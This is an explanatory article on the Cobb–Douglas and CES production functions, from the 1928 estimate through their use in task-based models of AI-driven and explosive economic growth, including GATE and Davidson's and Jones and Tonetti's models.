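# The Cobb–Douglas production function and its limits in AI growth models

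## The Cobb–Douglas function and the CES function that generalises it

A production function is a formula that gives output from the quantities of inputs used. The Cobb–Douglas production function relates the output of a firm, an industry or a country to its capital (machines, buildings and equipment) and its labour (the number of workers or the hours they work). Charles Cobb, a mathematician, and Paul Douglas, an economist, published it in 1928 in the paper "A Theory of Production", and it is still one of the most common production functions in economics.

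The Cobb–Douglas function assumes a fixed answer to how easily capital can replace labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1%. Under Cobb–Douglas, σ is always one. This assumption matters a great deal in models of AI-driven growth, which often describe economies with far more machines per worker than any on record. Depending on σ, the same rise in capital can multiply output many times over or barely double it. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of such models, mostly uses the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, which allows other values of σ and includes Cobb–Douglas as a special case.

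### The 1928 estimate

In the spring of 1927 Douglas was lecturing at Amherst College and collecting statistics for two books on wages. He plotted three series for US manufacturing from 1899 to 1922 on a logarithmic scale: the number of wage earners, the stock of fixed capital at constant prices, and physical output. As Douglas (1967), in *Comments on the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, recalled, the output curve generally lay between the other two, a quarter to a third of the way up from labour to capital. He asked Cobb, who taught mathematics at Amherst, for a function that would measure the effect of each input. Cobb suggested

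P = b·L^k·C^(1−k)

where P is output, L labour and C capital.

This suits the chart because in logarithms the formula becomes ln P = ln b + k·ln L + (1−k)·ln C, so apart from a constant the output curve is a weighted average of the two input curves. A curve a quarter of the way from labour to capital gives labour a weight of three quarters and capital a weight of one quarter. Cobb and Douglas fitted k by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors, and got P = 1.01·L^0.75·C^0.25.

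Each series was an index set to 100 in 1899. Felipe and Adams (2005), in *“A Theory of Production”: The Estimation of the Cobb-Douglas Function*, reprint the data, which show output at 240, labour at 161 and capital at 431 by 1922. For 1910, with labour at 144 and capital at 208, the formula gives 159, which matches the output index. It does less well at the end of the period. In 1921, a year of recession, it gives 193 against an actual 179, and in the recovery of 1922 it gives 208 against 240. The average error over the whole period was 4.2%, according to Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of Douglas's Production Function Research Program*. Douglas attributed the pattern of errors to his input series. The capital series counted machines in place, whether or not they were running, and the labour series counted workers rather than hours, so both overstated the inputs in use during a slump and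 understated them in a boom.

The capital series was the least reliable part. Census returns probably recorded capital at its original cost rather than its current value, and only some of them separated buildings and machinery from inventories and materials. Douglas filled the gaps with estimated trends and a price index built from partial data on basic commodities and wages. Sumner Slichter, who discussed the paper at the American Economic Association's December 1927 meeting, thought these problems left the results without significance.

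The National Bureau of Economic Research had estimated that wages and salaries made up 74% of the value added in manufacturing between 1909 and 1919, almost the same as the fitted exponent on labour. The two should agree under the theory of income that Douglas favoured, and the match made a strong impression on readers.

Biddle finds that most economists who commented on the paper objected to details but liked the approach, although Douglas remembered its reception as "very hostile". Cobb wrote cautiously that the purpose was "not to state results, but to illustrate a method of attack". The estimated exponents varied with the data. Handsaker and Douglas (1937) report in *The Theory of Marginal Productivity Tested by Data for Manufacturing* that, for the years up to 1916 alone, exponents of two thirds for labour and one third for capital came closer to actual output. Douglas's later studies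 settled near 0.65 and 0.35.

Johann Heinrich von Thünen and Knut Wicksell had both arrived at the formula long before Cobb and Douglas, as Humphrey (1997) points out in *Algebraic Production Functions and Their Uses Before Cobb-Douglas*. Biddle (2012) sees Cobb and Douglas's innovation as using the function to estimate the relation between inputs and output statistically, though Felipe and Adams doubt that its good fit reveals anything about technology.

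### What the formula implies

Economists now usually write the function as

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

with Y for output, K for capital, L for labour and α for a number between zero and one. In the 1928 estimate α was 0.25. The term A is total factor productivity, the part of output not accounted for by the quantities of capital and labour. Cobb and Douglas held it constant, which left no room for better technology, and the economist J. M. Clark complained of this within months. Douglas later accepted that an explicit measure of technological change was an improvement.

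If a country doubles both its capital and its labour, output doubles too, because A·(2K)^α·(2L)^(1−α) = 2Y. This property is called constant returns to scale, and Cobb and Douglas imposed it by making the exponents add up to one. When Douglas later estimated the two exponents separately, as David Durand had suggested, their sum was still very close to one.

Adding capital alone brings a smaller gain, and each extra machine adds less output than the one before. A 1% rise in capital raises output by about α per cent, so α is called the output elasticity of capital. If α is 0.25, doubling the capital stock with the same workforce raises output by only 19%. Doubling it again raises output by another 19% but takes twice as many new machines.

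If markets are competitive, the exponents also equal the shares of income that go to capital and labour. Employers in such markets pay each input its marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it. Trammell and Korinek give the usual reasoning that a rival firm would outbid anyone who paid less, and a firm would lay off any input that cost more. The marginal product of capital under Cobb–Douglas is α·Y/K, so the K units in use earn α·Y in total, a fraction α of output whatever the values of K and L. By the same steps, labour receives a fraction 1−α. The two payments add up to exactly total output, as they must under constant returns. A labour exponent of 0.75 therefore predicts that workers receive three quarters of the value added in manufacturing, which is why the 74% figure is of interest.

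The value of σ follows from the same two marginal products. Write w for the wage and r for the rental price of a unit of capital. Then

w/r = ((1−α)/α)·(K/L)

so if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of capital, firms end up using 1% more capital per worker. That is σ = 1.

Suppose the rental price of machines halves relative to wages. If σ is 1, as in the Cobb–Douglas function, firms use twice as many machines per worker. The fall in price and the rise in quantity cancel, so the ratio of spending on machines to spending on wages does not change. If σ is 0.5, substitution is harder, so firms use only about 41% more machines per worker and capital's income falls relative to labour's. If σ is 2, substitution is easier, so firms use four times as many machines per worker and capital's income doubles relative to labour's. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes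 when it is above 1.

John Hicks and Joan Robinson introduced the elasticity of substitution independently in 1932 and 1933, so Cobb and Douglas could not have described their formula in these terms in 1928. But the cancellation explains much of the function's success. In the United States after the Second World War, capital per worker rose steadily while the split of income between capital and labour seemed roughly constant. According to Miller's Congressional Budget Office working paper, *An Assessment of CES and Cobb-Douglas Production Functions* (2008), this first led many economists to believe that σ was one. Cobb–Douglas was also convenient, because it gives simple, exact solutions to many problems that are messy with other functions. Leontief, in *International Comparison of Factor Costs and Factor Use*, thought that it had survived its critics essentially through its "convenient simplicity".

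Growth theorists had a further reason to use the Cobb–Douglas function. In standard theory, growth can be steady while the price of computers and other equipment falls exponentially only if the production function is Cobb–Douglas. Jones (2003), in *Growth, Capital Shares, and a New Perspective on Production Functions*, sets out that argument but rejects the evidence behind it, because capital's share of income has shown large trends and swings in many countries and industries.

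### Letting the elasticity vary

In 1961 Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow published "Capital-Labor Substitution and Economic Efficiency", which introduced the CES function to economics. The paper had an immediate and substantial effect on research, according to Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*. Leaving out the productivity term, the function is

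Y = (α·K^ρ + (1−α)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The new symbol ρ is the substitution parameter, and it can take any value up to one. Returns to scale are still constant, because doubling K and L multiplies the bracket by 2^ρ, and the outer exponent turns that factor back into 2.

To find σ, take the marginal products again. Their ratio is now

w/r = ((1−α)/α)·(K/L)^(1−ρ)

A 1% rise in w/r therefore goes with a rise of 1/(1−ρ) per cent in capital per worker, which gives σ = 1/(1−ρ). This elasticity is the same at every combination of capital and labour, hence the name "constant elasticity". Capital and labour are complements when ρ is negative and substitutes when it is positive.

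The formula is undefined at ρ = 0 because it would require dividing by zero, but it has a well-defined limit as ρ approaches 0. When ρ is very small, K^ρ is close to 1 + ρ·ln K, and likewise for L. Substituting these approximations into the formula and taking logarithms eliminates ρ and leaves ln Y = α·ln K + (1−α)·ln L, which is the Cobb–Douglas function in logarithmic form.

As ρ falls towards minus infinity, σ goes to zero and output tends to the smaller of K and L. The inputs are then needed in fixed proportions, as with lorries and drivers, where a second lorry is useless without a second driver. When ρ = 1, σ is infinite and output is α·K + (1−α)·L. The inputs are then perfect substitutes, so machines can replace workers at a fixed rate however many machines there already are.

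Under the CES function, income shares can vary with capital per worker. The ratio of capital's income to labour's is (α/(1−α))·(K/L)^ρ, which rises with capital per worker if ρ is positive and falls if ρ is negative. The ratio is constant only when ρ = 0, the Cobb–Douglas case, so only then does α equal capital's share whatever the quantities of capital and labour.

### A thousandfold rise in capital

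Take equal weights, α = 0.5, and hold labour at 1 while capital grows from 1 to 1,000. Output is as follows.

| Capital | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10.0 | 30.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 31.6 | 266 |

With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula reduces to Y = 2/(1/K + 1/L). As capital grows, 1/K approaches zero and output approaches a ceiling of 2. Labour has become a bottleneck, an input that limits output however much there is of the other. Under Cobb–Douglas, output is the square root of capital, so it has no ceiling, but every tenfold rise in capital multiplies it by only about 3.2. With σ at 2, output eventually grows almost in proportion to capital, staying a little over a quarter of it, and the fixed supply of labour barely limits it.

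Income shares also diverge. Capital and labour each start with half of income in all three cases, but by the time capital reaches 1,000, its share is about 0.1% with σ at 0.5, still 50% under Cobb–Douglas, and 97% with σ at 2. Wages can be high even when labour's share is small. If employers pay marginal products, the wage rises to about 4 times its starting level with σ at 0.5, 32 times under Cobb–Douglas, and 16 times with σ at 2.

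The top rows of the table are nearly identical because the three functions have the same output and the same marginal products at the baseline. They differ only in how quickly the return to extra capital falls, which makes little difference near that point. Miller calls a group of CES functions matched at a baseline in this way a "family".

In Cobb and Douglas's data, capital per worker rose only about 2.7 times between 1899 and 1922. With α at 0.25 and productivity unchanged, this raises output per worker by 19% if σ is 0.5, by 28% if σ is one (the Cobb–Douglas case) and by 34% if σ is 2. The output levels for the two alternatives are within about 7% of the Cobb–Douglas level, while the fitted formula missed the actual output of 1922 by 13%. The choice of σ therefore matters little for describing those years, but it largely determines the predicted output when capital grows a thousandfold.

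Miller saw no strong reason for forecasters to give up Cobb–Douglas for projections under current policies, but he thought it might be too restrictive for studying policies that change the returns to capital or labour, such as taxes on either.

The CES function also makes a strong assumption, that σ is the same in every row of the table. Trammell and Korinek warn that σ may vary in practice. Substitution could be easy while labour is plentiful relative to capital and hard once it is scarce, or the other way round, and it could change over time for reasons unrelated to the quantities of capital and labour. A value of σ measured at today's ratio of capital to labour may therefore be a poor guide to an economy with a thousand times as much capital per worker.

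## How the elasticity decides whether partial automation can make growth explode

Economists usually model automation by dividing production into many tasks, some for people and some for machines, and studying what happens as machines take over more of them. They call these task-based models. The automated share, f, is the fraction of tasks that machines perform. In these models, the elasticity σ describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

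Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) worked out how f and σ interact in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, and several later growth models build on their work. Automating only some of the tasks can make growth explode if σ is exactly one, the Cobb–Douglas case, but not if σ is below one. "Explode" means that the growth rate rises without limit, not just that it passes a threshold such as 30% a year.

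### When tasks combine by Cobb–Douglas

The starting point is a model by the economist Joseph Zeira. Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, studied innovations that save labour but need more capital, and used them to help explain why some countries are so much more productive than others. In the simplified version that Aghion and colleagues use, output is a Cobb–Douglas combination of n tasks. If all tasks have equal weight, this is

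Y = A·(X₁·X₂·…·Xₙ)^(1/n)

where X₁ is the amount of the first task, and so on. A unit of labour produces one unit of any task. Once engineers have automated a task, a unit of capital can do the same. Firms then spread their capital evenly over the automated tasks and their workers evenly over the rest, and the formula reduces, apart from a constant, to

Y = A·K^f·L^(1−f)

This is the Cobb–Douglas function again, with the automated share in place of α, so α now rises whenever machines take over another task.

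Automation then raises the long-run growth rate. Suppose that the workforce is constant, that people invest a constant fraction of output, and that A grows at a rate g. In the long run capital grows as fast as output, so output growth equals g plus α times itself, which gives

growth of output per person = g/(1−α)

With g at 1%, growth is 1.5% a year when α is one third and 10% when α is 0.9. Better technology raises output, part of the extra output goes into new machines, and those machines raise output again. Each round adds more when machines perform a larger share of tasks.

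But automation has been going on since the Industrial Revolution, so growth and capital's share of income should both have risen. Nicholas Kaldor observed in 1961 that both were fairly stable over time, and this describes the United States well for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested one possible explanation: people invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones, so f stays constant. Aghion and colleagues instead changed the elasticity.

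### The Baumol effect

In their version the tasks are complements, so ρ is below zero. Each automated task gets K/f units of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1−f) units of labour. Putting these amounts into a CES function of the tasks gives

Y = A·[f^(1−ρ)·K^ρ + (1−f)^(1−ρ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1, and with A and L set to 1 the formula becomes Y = 1/(f²/K + (1−f)²). With no automation, output is 1. As capital grows without limit, the f²/K term shrinks to zero and output approaches a ceiling of 1/(1−f)². The ceiling is 4 when machines perform half the tasks, 100 when they perform 90%, and 10,000 when they perform 99%. With f at 0.9, 81 units of capital produce an output of 50, and 8,100 units produce only 99.

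Halving the number of tasks left to people quadruples the ceiling in this example. Each remaining task gets twice as much labour, which doubles output, and half as many tasks limit output, which doubles it again. For any σ below one, the ceiling is (1−f)^(−1/(1−σ)), which rises steeply as σ approaches one.

| Automated share | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 4 | 32 | no ceiling |
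| 0.9 | 18 | 100 | 100,000 | no ceiling |
| 0.99 | 316 | 10,000 | 10 billion | no ceiling |

Output can grow quickly even when it has a ceiling, because automating more tasks raises the ceiling. With σ at 0.5, increasing the automated share of tasks from 50% to 99% multiplies the ceiling by 2,500. If that took 50 years and capital kept pace, output would grow by about 17% a year throughout. Growth would then stop if automation stopped and A stayed constant.

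The same formula explains why capital's share of income need not rise with automation. The ratio of capital's income to labour's is

(f/(1−f))^(1−ρ)·(K/L)^ρ

More automation raises the ratio of capital income to labour income. More capital per worker lowers it because ρ is negative. Machine-made goods become so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their income on them, even though they buy more. With σ at 0.5, half the tasks automated and equal amounts of capital and labour, capital earns 50% of income. If capital then grows a hundredfold, its share falls to 1%. If the automated fraction of tasks, f, also rises to 0.9, capital's share is 45%.

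William Baumol described the second force, now called the Baumol effect or "cost disease", in 1967. Sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow productivity growth, perhaps including many services, take up a growing share. Growth then depends on what is essential and hard to improve, even if everything else improves quickly.

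### Steady growth with almost everything automated

If engineers automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it. As labour concentrates in fewer and fewer tasks, the ceiling on output rises at a constant rate. With σ at 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year makes output grow by about 2% a year in the long run, even without other technical progress.

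In a simulation along these lines by Aghion and colleagues, growth settles at 2%. Capital's share of income starts at zero and levels off near one third, so workers still earn about two thirds when machines do nearly everything. That final share depends on how much capital the economy accumulates. If σ is 0.5 and the capital stock settles at three times annual output, capital's share is exactly one third.

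Philip Trammell, who evaluated the work for The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2023 set of public reviews, thought this model was arguably the most reasonable simple account of past automation. He saw it as a powerful argument that AI will bring only "more of the same" for the foreseeable future. In an ordinary CES function, the long-run rise in both capital's share and the ratio of capital to output would normally imply that σ is above one, but much other evidence puts it below one. The task model let him reconcile these findings, because in it automation can raise capital's share even though the tasks are complements.

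Steady growth needs two conditions that may not hold. First, automation must not run ahead of investment. If there are too few machines for all the tasks they could do, people still do some of those tasks, and Trammell and Korinek point out that an extra machine is then a perfect substitute for an extra worker. Capital's share can then approach 100%, and output grows in proportion to capital. Second, automation must be the only form of technical progress. Real machines also improve, as when the tractor replaced the plough, and Aghion and colleagues found that growth is then generally not steady. In a second simulation, they let A grow by 2% a year and chose a path of automation that kept capital's share constant. Growth accelerated for as long as automation continued.

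### Automating research

So far A has grown at a given rate or not at all. But people produce new ideas too, and machines can take over research tasks just as they take over tasks in a factory. Let A now stand for the stock of ideas, S for the number of researchers, and Ȧ for the ideas added each year. Aghion and colleagues write

Ȧ = A^φ·F(K, S)

where F is the same task-based function as before, now applied to research. The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is positive, past discoveries make research more productive. If it is negative, the easy discoveries are gone and each new one takes more effort.

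What a one-time rise in the automated share of research does in the long run depends on σ.

With σ below one, researchers are the bottleneck. Raising the share from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the effective research effort by up to 25 if σ is 0.5. If φ is zero, the stock of ideas ends up 25 times as large as it would otherwise have been. Growth speeds up on the way there, and then returns to its old rate, which depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. (This holds for any φ below one. At φ = 1 the growth rate itself rises for good.)

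When σ = 1, partial automation permanently raises the long-run growth rate, as in Zeira's model, because capital grows along with the ideas it helps to produce. If φ = 0 and the population and the number of researchers both grow by 1% a year, ideas grow by 1% a year without automation and by 2% if machines perform half the research tasks.

If σ is above one, research output eventually depends on capital alone, and researchers are no longer necessary. If φ is also positive, incomes become infinite at a finite date, even if no more tasks are automated. Aghion and colleagues gave this as one reason to treat σ below one as the natural case.

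Continuing automation has a different effect from a one-time rise in automation. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, effective research effort can grow exponentially with a constant number of researchers. Ideas can then keep growing without population growth, even when σ is below one.

### Full automation

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. No real economy produces an infinite amount, so this finite-time singularity is a sign that the model is no longer valid.

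Full automation can produce either kind of explosion, whatever the value of σ. When f reaches 1, labour drops out of the CES formula and output is A·K, so machines can build more machines without human labour. If people invest 20% of output, 5% of machines wear out each year and A is 0.5, the capital stock grows by 5% a year. Capital growth rises to 15% when A doubles and to 35% when it doubles again. Steady technical progress therefore makes growth accelerate without limit, which is a Type I explosion.

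Automating all research but not the production of goods can lead to a Type II explosion if φ is positive. A simplified equation, Ȧ = A^(1+φ), shows why. If φ = 1 and A starts at 1, the stock of ideas doubles in half a unit of time, then in a quarter, then in an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time. If φ is zero, the doubling time is constant, and if φ is negative, it lengthens. Aghion and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that ideas are on average getting harder to find, so automating research may not be enough by itself to cause an explosion.

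Fully automating both sectors removes that condition. Trammell pointed out in his review for The Unjournal that the model then always reaches a finite-time singularity, however fast ideas get harder to find. He thought this could have been the paper's headline result, but its authors never quite stated it. In their reply, they agreed with all his points.

Bottlenecks may remain even once machines can do every task. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and face physical limits to their efficiency. If an essential process cannot improve much, it holds back growth just as a task that only people can do would. Private incentives could also fail. If new innovations displace old ones almost at once, each earns too little to pay for any human research still needed.

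Trammell and Korinek work out a case in which natural resources, a more familiar constraint, combine with the other inputs in a Cobb–Douglas function. Resources earn less than 5% of income. If machines replaced all labour and capital's exponent rose to 0.95, growth would be g/0.05, or 20% a year with g at 1%. Scarce resources would stop the acceleration in this case, but the economy would still grow far faster than it does today.

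These results assume that people keep investing. Seth Benzell, the other reviewer for The Unjournal, criticised the assumption of a constant investment rate. In models he had worked on, young people save out of their wages, so automation that moves income from them to older owners of capital can reduce saving, sometimes by enough to lower output. However, Trammell and Korinek show that if investors have standard preferences, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

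### Partial automation under Cobb–Douglas

If σ is below one and people keep a fixed share of the tasks, growth does not explode. Under Cobb–Douglas it can. Aghion and colleagues give the conditions in a model with two equations:

Y = A^ψ·K^α·L^(1−α)

Ȧ = K^β·S^λ·A^φ

The automated share is α in the production of goods and β in research, and both are below one. The exponent ψ (which the paper calls σ) is the percentage rise in output when the stock of ideas rises by 1%. As before, φ is the effect of existing ideas on research, here below one. The exponent λ on researchers does not affect the result. Population and the number of researchers are constant, and people invest a constant fraction of output. Growth explodes, with a finite-time singularity, if

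γ = [ψ/(1−α)]·[β/(1−φ)] > 1

If α, β and φ are all 1/2, the first bracket is 2ψ and the second is 1, so γ = 2ψ. Growth explodes if ψ is above 1/2, even though people still do half the work in both sectors.

The two brackets describe the two halves of a loop. A 1% rise in ideas raises output by ψ per cent, and the extra investment that follows eventually raises capital by ψ/(1−α) per cent. A 1% rise in capital makes research more productive and eventually raises the stock of ideas by β/(1−φ) per cent. The product of the two brackets, γ, is the effect of one trip around the loop. With ψ = 1 in the example, 1% more ideas lead to 2% more capital and then 2% more ideas, and the next trip leads to 4% more ideas. If γ is below one, each trip adds less than the one before and the process fades. If γ is exactly one, growth is steady.

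If ideas get much harder to find, the loop needs far more automation to make growth explode. Suppose φ is −2 and ψ is 1. With α at one third, γ is below one even if machines do all the research, so growth does not explode. With α at 0.8, growth explodes once machines perform more than 60% of research tasks, and with α at 0.9, the threshold falls to 30%.

Trammell and Korinek give a quick derivation. If capital stays proportional to output, capital is proportional to A^(ψ/(1−α)). Substituting this into the second equation makes the growth rate of ideas proportional to A^(βψ/(1−α) − (1−φ)), where the exponent is positive exactly when γ exceeds one. But in an explosion investment cannot keep capital proportional to output, so a full proof has to track capital and A together.

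Aghion and colleagues' first proof was wrong. It was meant to show that the square of the growth rate of ideas is always greater than A^(γ−1), but the last step added the exponents incorrectly. With α, β and φ at 1/2 and ψ at 1, the correct sum is −1/2, not the 1 that the proof required, so the lower bound shrinks as ideas accumulate and cannot establish that growth accelerates. Trammell found the error and gave a correct proof, as Charles Jones acknowledges in an annotated copy of the 2019 chapter by Aghion and colleagues.

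Jones suspected that there was a cleaner argument, and used the problem to test AI models. In January 2026 he posted one by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The proof, in Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, replaces the two variables with k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ). Leaving out depreciation and constants, the equations become

k̇ = a^(ψ/(1−φ)) and ȧ = k^(β/(1−α))

where the dots again mean change per year. The product of the two exponents is γ. Combining the equations shows that a eventually grows at least as fast as a constant times a^η, where η is above one exactly when γ is. In the example with ψ = 1, η is 1.5. A variable that grows in this way becomes infinite at a finite date, and depreciation is too weak to prevent it. The condition γ > 1 therefore stands.

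The Cobb–Douglas case applies only when σ is exactly one, but values just below one give similar results for a long time. If σ is 0.95 and machines perform half the tasks in goods production, extra capital can raise output to at most about a million times that of labour alone. Such an economy could grow enormously along the Cobb–Douglas path before the shortage of labour slowed it down. If σ is 0.5, output can reach at most four times that of labour alone, and the shortage would slow growth almost from the start.

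## Four AI growth models and the production functions they use

This section compares four of the models that researchers built between 2023 and 2026 to quantify these arguments. Three combine tasks with σ below one, and the fourth starts from Cobb–Douglas and then relaxes it. Their results range from growth of about 3% a year for decades to infinite output within six years.

### Davidson's compute-centric framework

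Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* in 2023. "Compute" means the amount of calculation used to train and run AI systems. Davidson wanted to know how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do them all. In his model, investors buy chips and pay for research into better chips and software. More compute lets AI do more tasks, which increases output and research, and these in turn lead to more compute.

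Davidson used CES functions for hardware research, software research, and the production of goods and services. He chose negative values of ρ, which make the inputs complements, and noted that this gives a slower takeoff than Cobb–Douglas would. His median estimate for the whole transition was still only about three years.

### GATE

*GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model from the research institute Epoch AI, is a more complete model of the economy built on similar foundations. It has three parts. The first turns spending on chips and research into "effective compute", a measure of both the quantity of computation and the efficiency of the software. The second turns effective compute into automation. Compute for training determines which tasks AI can do, and compute for running the trained systems determines how many "digital workers" are available to do them. The third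 calculates output, some of which pays for more compute.

The production function has two layers. The inner layer is a CES function that combines labour tasks, done by people or AI, into effective labour. Its ρ is −0.65, so σ is about 0.61. The outer layer combines effective labour with ordinary capital and a fixed factor, such as land, under constant returns to scale.

Growth in GATE can exceed 20% a year when AI performs only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year, Epoch AI's threshold for explosive growth, when AI performs roughly 50–70%. Growth can be this fast with complementary tasks because the ceiling on output rises as machines take over more of them. With σ at 0.61, automating 30% of tasks can multiply effective labour by at most 2.5. If that gain arrives over five years, effective labour grows by about 20% a year. The limit rises to 5.8 times at 50% automation and 21 times at 70%,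 so growth can stay high as long as automation continues quickly.

These limits apply if displaced workers move to the tasks AI cannot yet do. GATE also allows the opposite extreme, in which those workers leave the labour force. The limit at 30% automation is then only 1.7 times, because the remaining tasks get no extra workers.

With its default settings, GATE predicted growth of 23% in 2027, a figure its developers doubted. One reason for caution is that the model calculates the investment that would be best for society if a single planner could foresee the whole course of AI development, rather than simulating real investors. Expanding the stock of chips or other capital quickly is costly in the model, which slows construction, but doubt about whether AI will work never delays investment. Two optional settings make the investors more realistic. One makes them uncertain about how much compute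 automation requires, and the other makes them ignore part of the benefit that their research brings to others. Both reduce investment and so slow automation.

The economist Ben Golub criticised GATE for keeping the complementarity between tasks fixed. If σ fell from 0.61 to 0.3 by the time AI performed 70% of tasks, effective labour could reach at most 5.6 times its original level, rather than 21 times. σ could also rise if firms learned to reorganise production around the tasks that AI does well. Epoch AI also lists the fixed set of tasks as a limitation of the model, since new tasks could appear and some could be much harder to automate than others.

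### A Cobb–Douglas model of research feedback

In 2026 Davidson returned to the subject with the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ask in their title, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, and by "explosive" they mean growth that keeps accelerating. Their baseline is Cobb–Douglas, so the output elasticity of AI labour equals the automated share of tasks. Growth keeps accelerating if

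f_Y + f_S + 5·f_H + 0.53·f_A > 1

The automated share is f_Y in the production of goods and services, f_S in software research, f_H in hardware research and f_A in research on all other technology.

The condition is easiest to understand by following an extra 1% of AI labour around the economy. The quantity of AI labour depends on how many chips there are, how good they are and how efficiently the software uses them. The extra AI labour has four effects on these:

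- It raises output by f_Y per cent once other capital has adjusted, and the extra output buys f_Y per cent more chips.
- It raises the effort going into software research by f_S per cent, which eventually makes software f_S per cent more efficient.
- It raises effort in hardware research by f_H per cent. The returns there are much higher, so chips eventually become 5·f_H per cent better.
- It raises effort in other research by f_A per cent. Better general technology then increases output, and with it the number of chips, by 0.53·f_A per cent.

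As with the condition γ > 1, growth accelerates if one trip around the loop adds more than the original 1%.

The coefficients determine which kind of automation matters most. Automating a little over 20% of hardware research is enough by itself. Automating all software research brings the total to exactly one, so a small amount of automation in another activity is also needed. Automating all other research contributes only 0.53, which is not enough by itself. If the automated share is the same in all four activities, the threshold is 1/7.53, or about 13%.

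That low threshold depends heavily on hardware. If the coefficient on hardware research were 1 instead of 5, the threshold would be 28%, so a slowdown in chip improvement would raise it substantially.

In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues automate all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other activities. The left-hand side of the condition is then about 1.33, and the model reaches a finite-time singularity within six years.

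These results assume σ = 1. The paper also models bottlenecks with a CES function, where the output elasticity of AI labour falls as AI labour becomes more plentiful. If σ is 0.5, half of all tasks are automated, and AI labour equals human labour, a 1% increase in AI labour raises output by 0.5%, as under Cobb–Douglas. Once AI labour reaches ten times human labour, the same 1% increase raises output by only 0.09%.

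More automation can offset this. If the automated share rises from 50% to 76% while AI labour grows tenfold, the output elasticity stays at 0.5. In general, the elasticity stays constant if f/(1−f) grows at (1−σ) times the growth rate of the ratio of AI labour to human labour. The table gives the automated share needed to keep the elasticity at 0.5.

| AI labour relative to human labour | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
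|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 86% | 76% | 61% |
| 100 | 98% | 91% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 97% | 80% |

So bottlenecks do not prevent accelerating growth if automation advances fast enough, as Davidson and colleagues conclude. But the required pace can be very fast. If σ is 0.2, people must be left with only one task in 250 by the time AI labour has grown a thousandfold.

If automation stops, the remaining human tasks eventually end the acceleration, but this can take a long time, and the economy could expand a great deal first. With σ still at 0.5, the same automated share in all four activities, and the other coefficients unchanged, the output elasticity must stay above 13% for the condition to hold. It falls below that level once AI labour exceeds about 6.5 times human labour if half of tasks are automated, or about 530 times if 90% are.

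### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates the pace of automation from American economic history and calls bottlenecks "weak links". The other three models derive the pace mainly from assumptions about AI.

As in Aghion and colleagues' model, output combines a fixed set of complementary tasks. Firms automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself does not raise productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because machines improve faster than people do.

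How much weak links limit GDP depends on σ. Suppose AI took over the cognitive tasks that account for a third of GDP and performed them with infinite productivity, while the inputs to all other tasks stayed the same. GDP would rise by less than a fifth if σ were 0.3, rise by 50% if σ were 0.5, and more than triple if σ were 0.75. Under Cobb–Douglas, it would become infinite. This calculation leaves out gains from moving the displaced workers to other tasks, so it understates how much GDP could eventually rise.

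To estimate past automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list essential tasks in several parts of the economy and rate how far each was automated in different decades. Across American private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

Concentrating workers on fewer tasks raises measured labour productivity by the automation rate divided by 1−σ. With σ at 0.3, this comes to 2.4% a year, slightly more than the 2.3% growth in labour-augmenting productivity in the data. That leaves almost no growth to attribute to people getting better at their tasks. Nearly all growth in total factor productivity, 1.2% a year, must then come from machines, so they must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at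 least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would have been lost.

These estimates depend on ChatGPT's judgement. In a January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called its use the key "weak link" in their results. In their March 2026 version, they test what happens if the true automation rate was half the estimate. The minimum gap between how fast machines and people improved then falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, so we can no longer conclude from the history that machines improved much faster than people.

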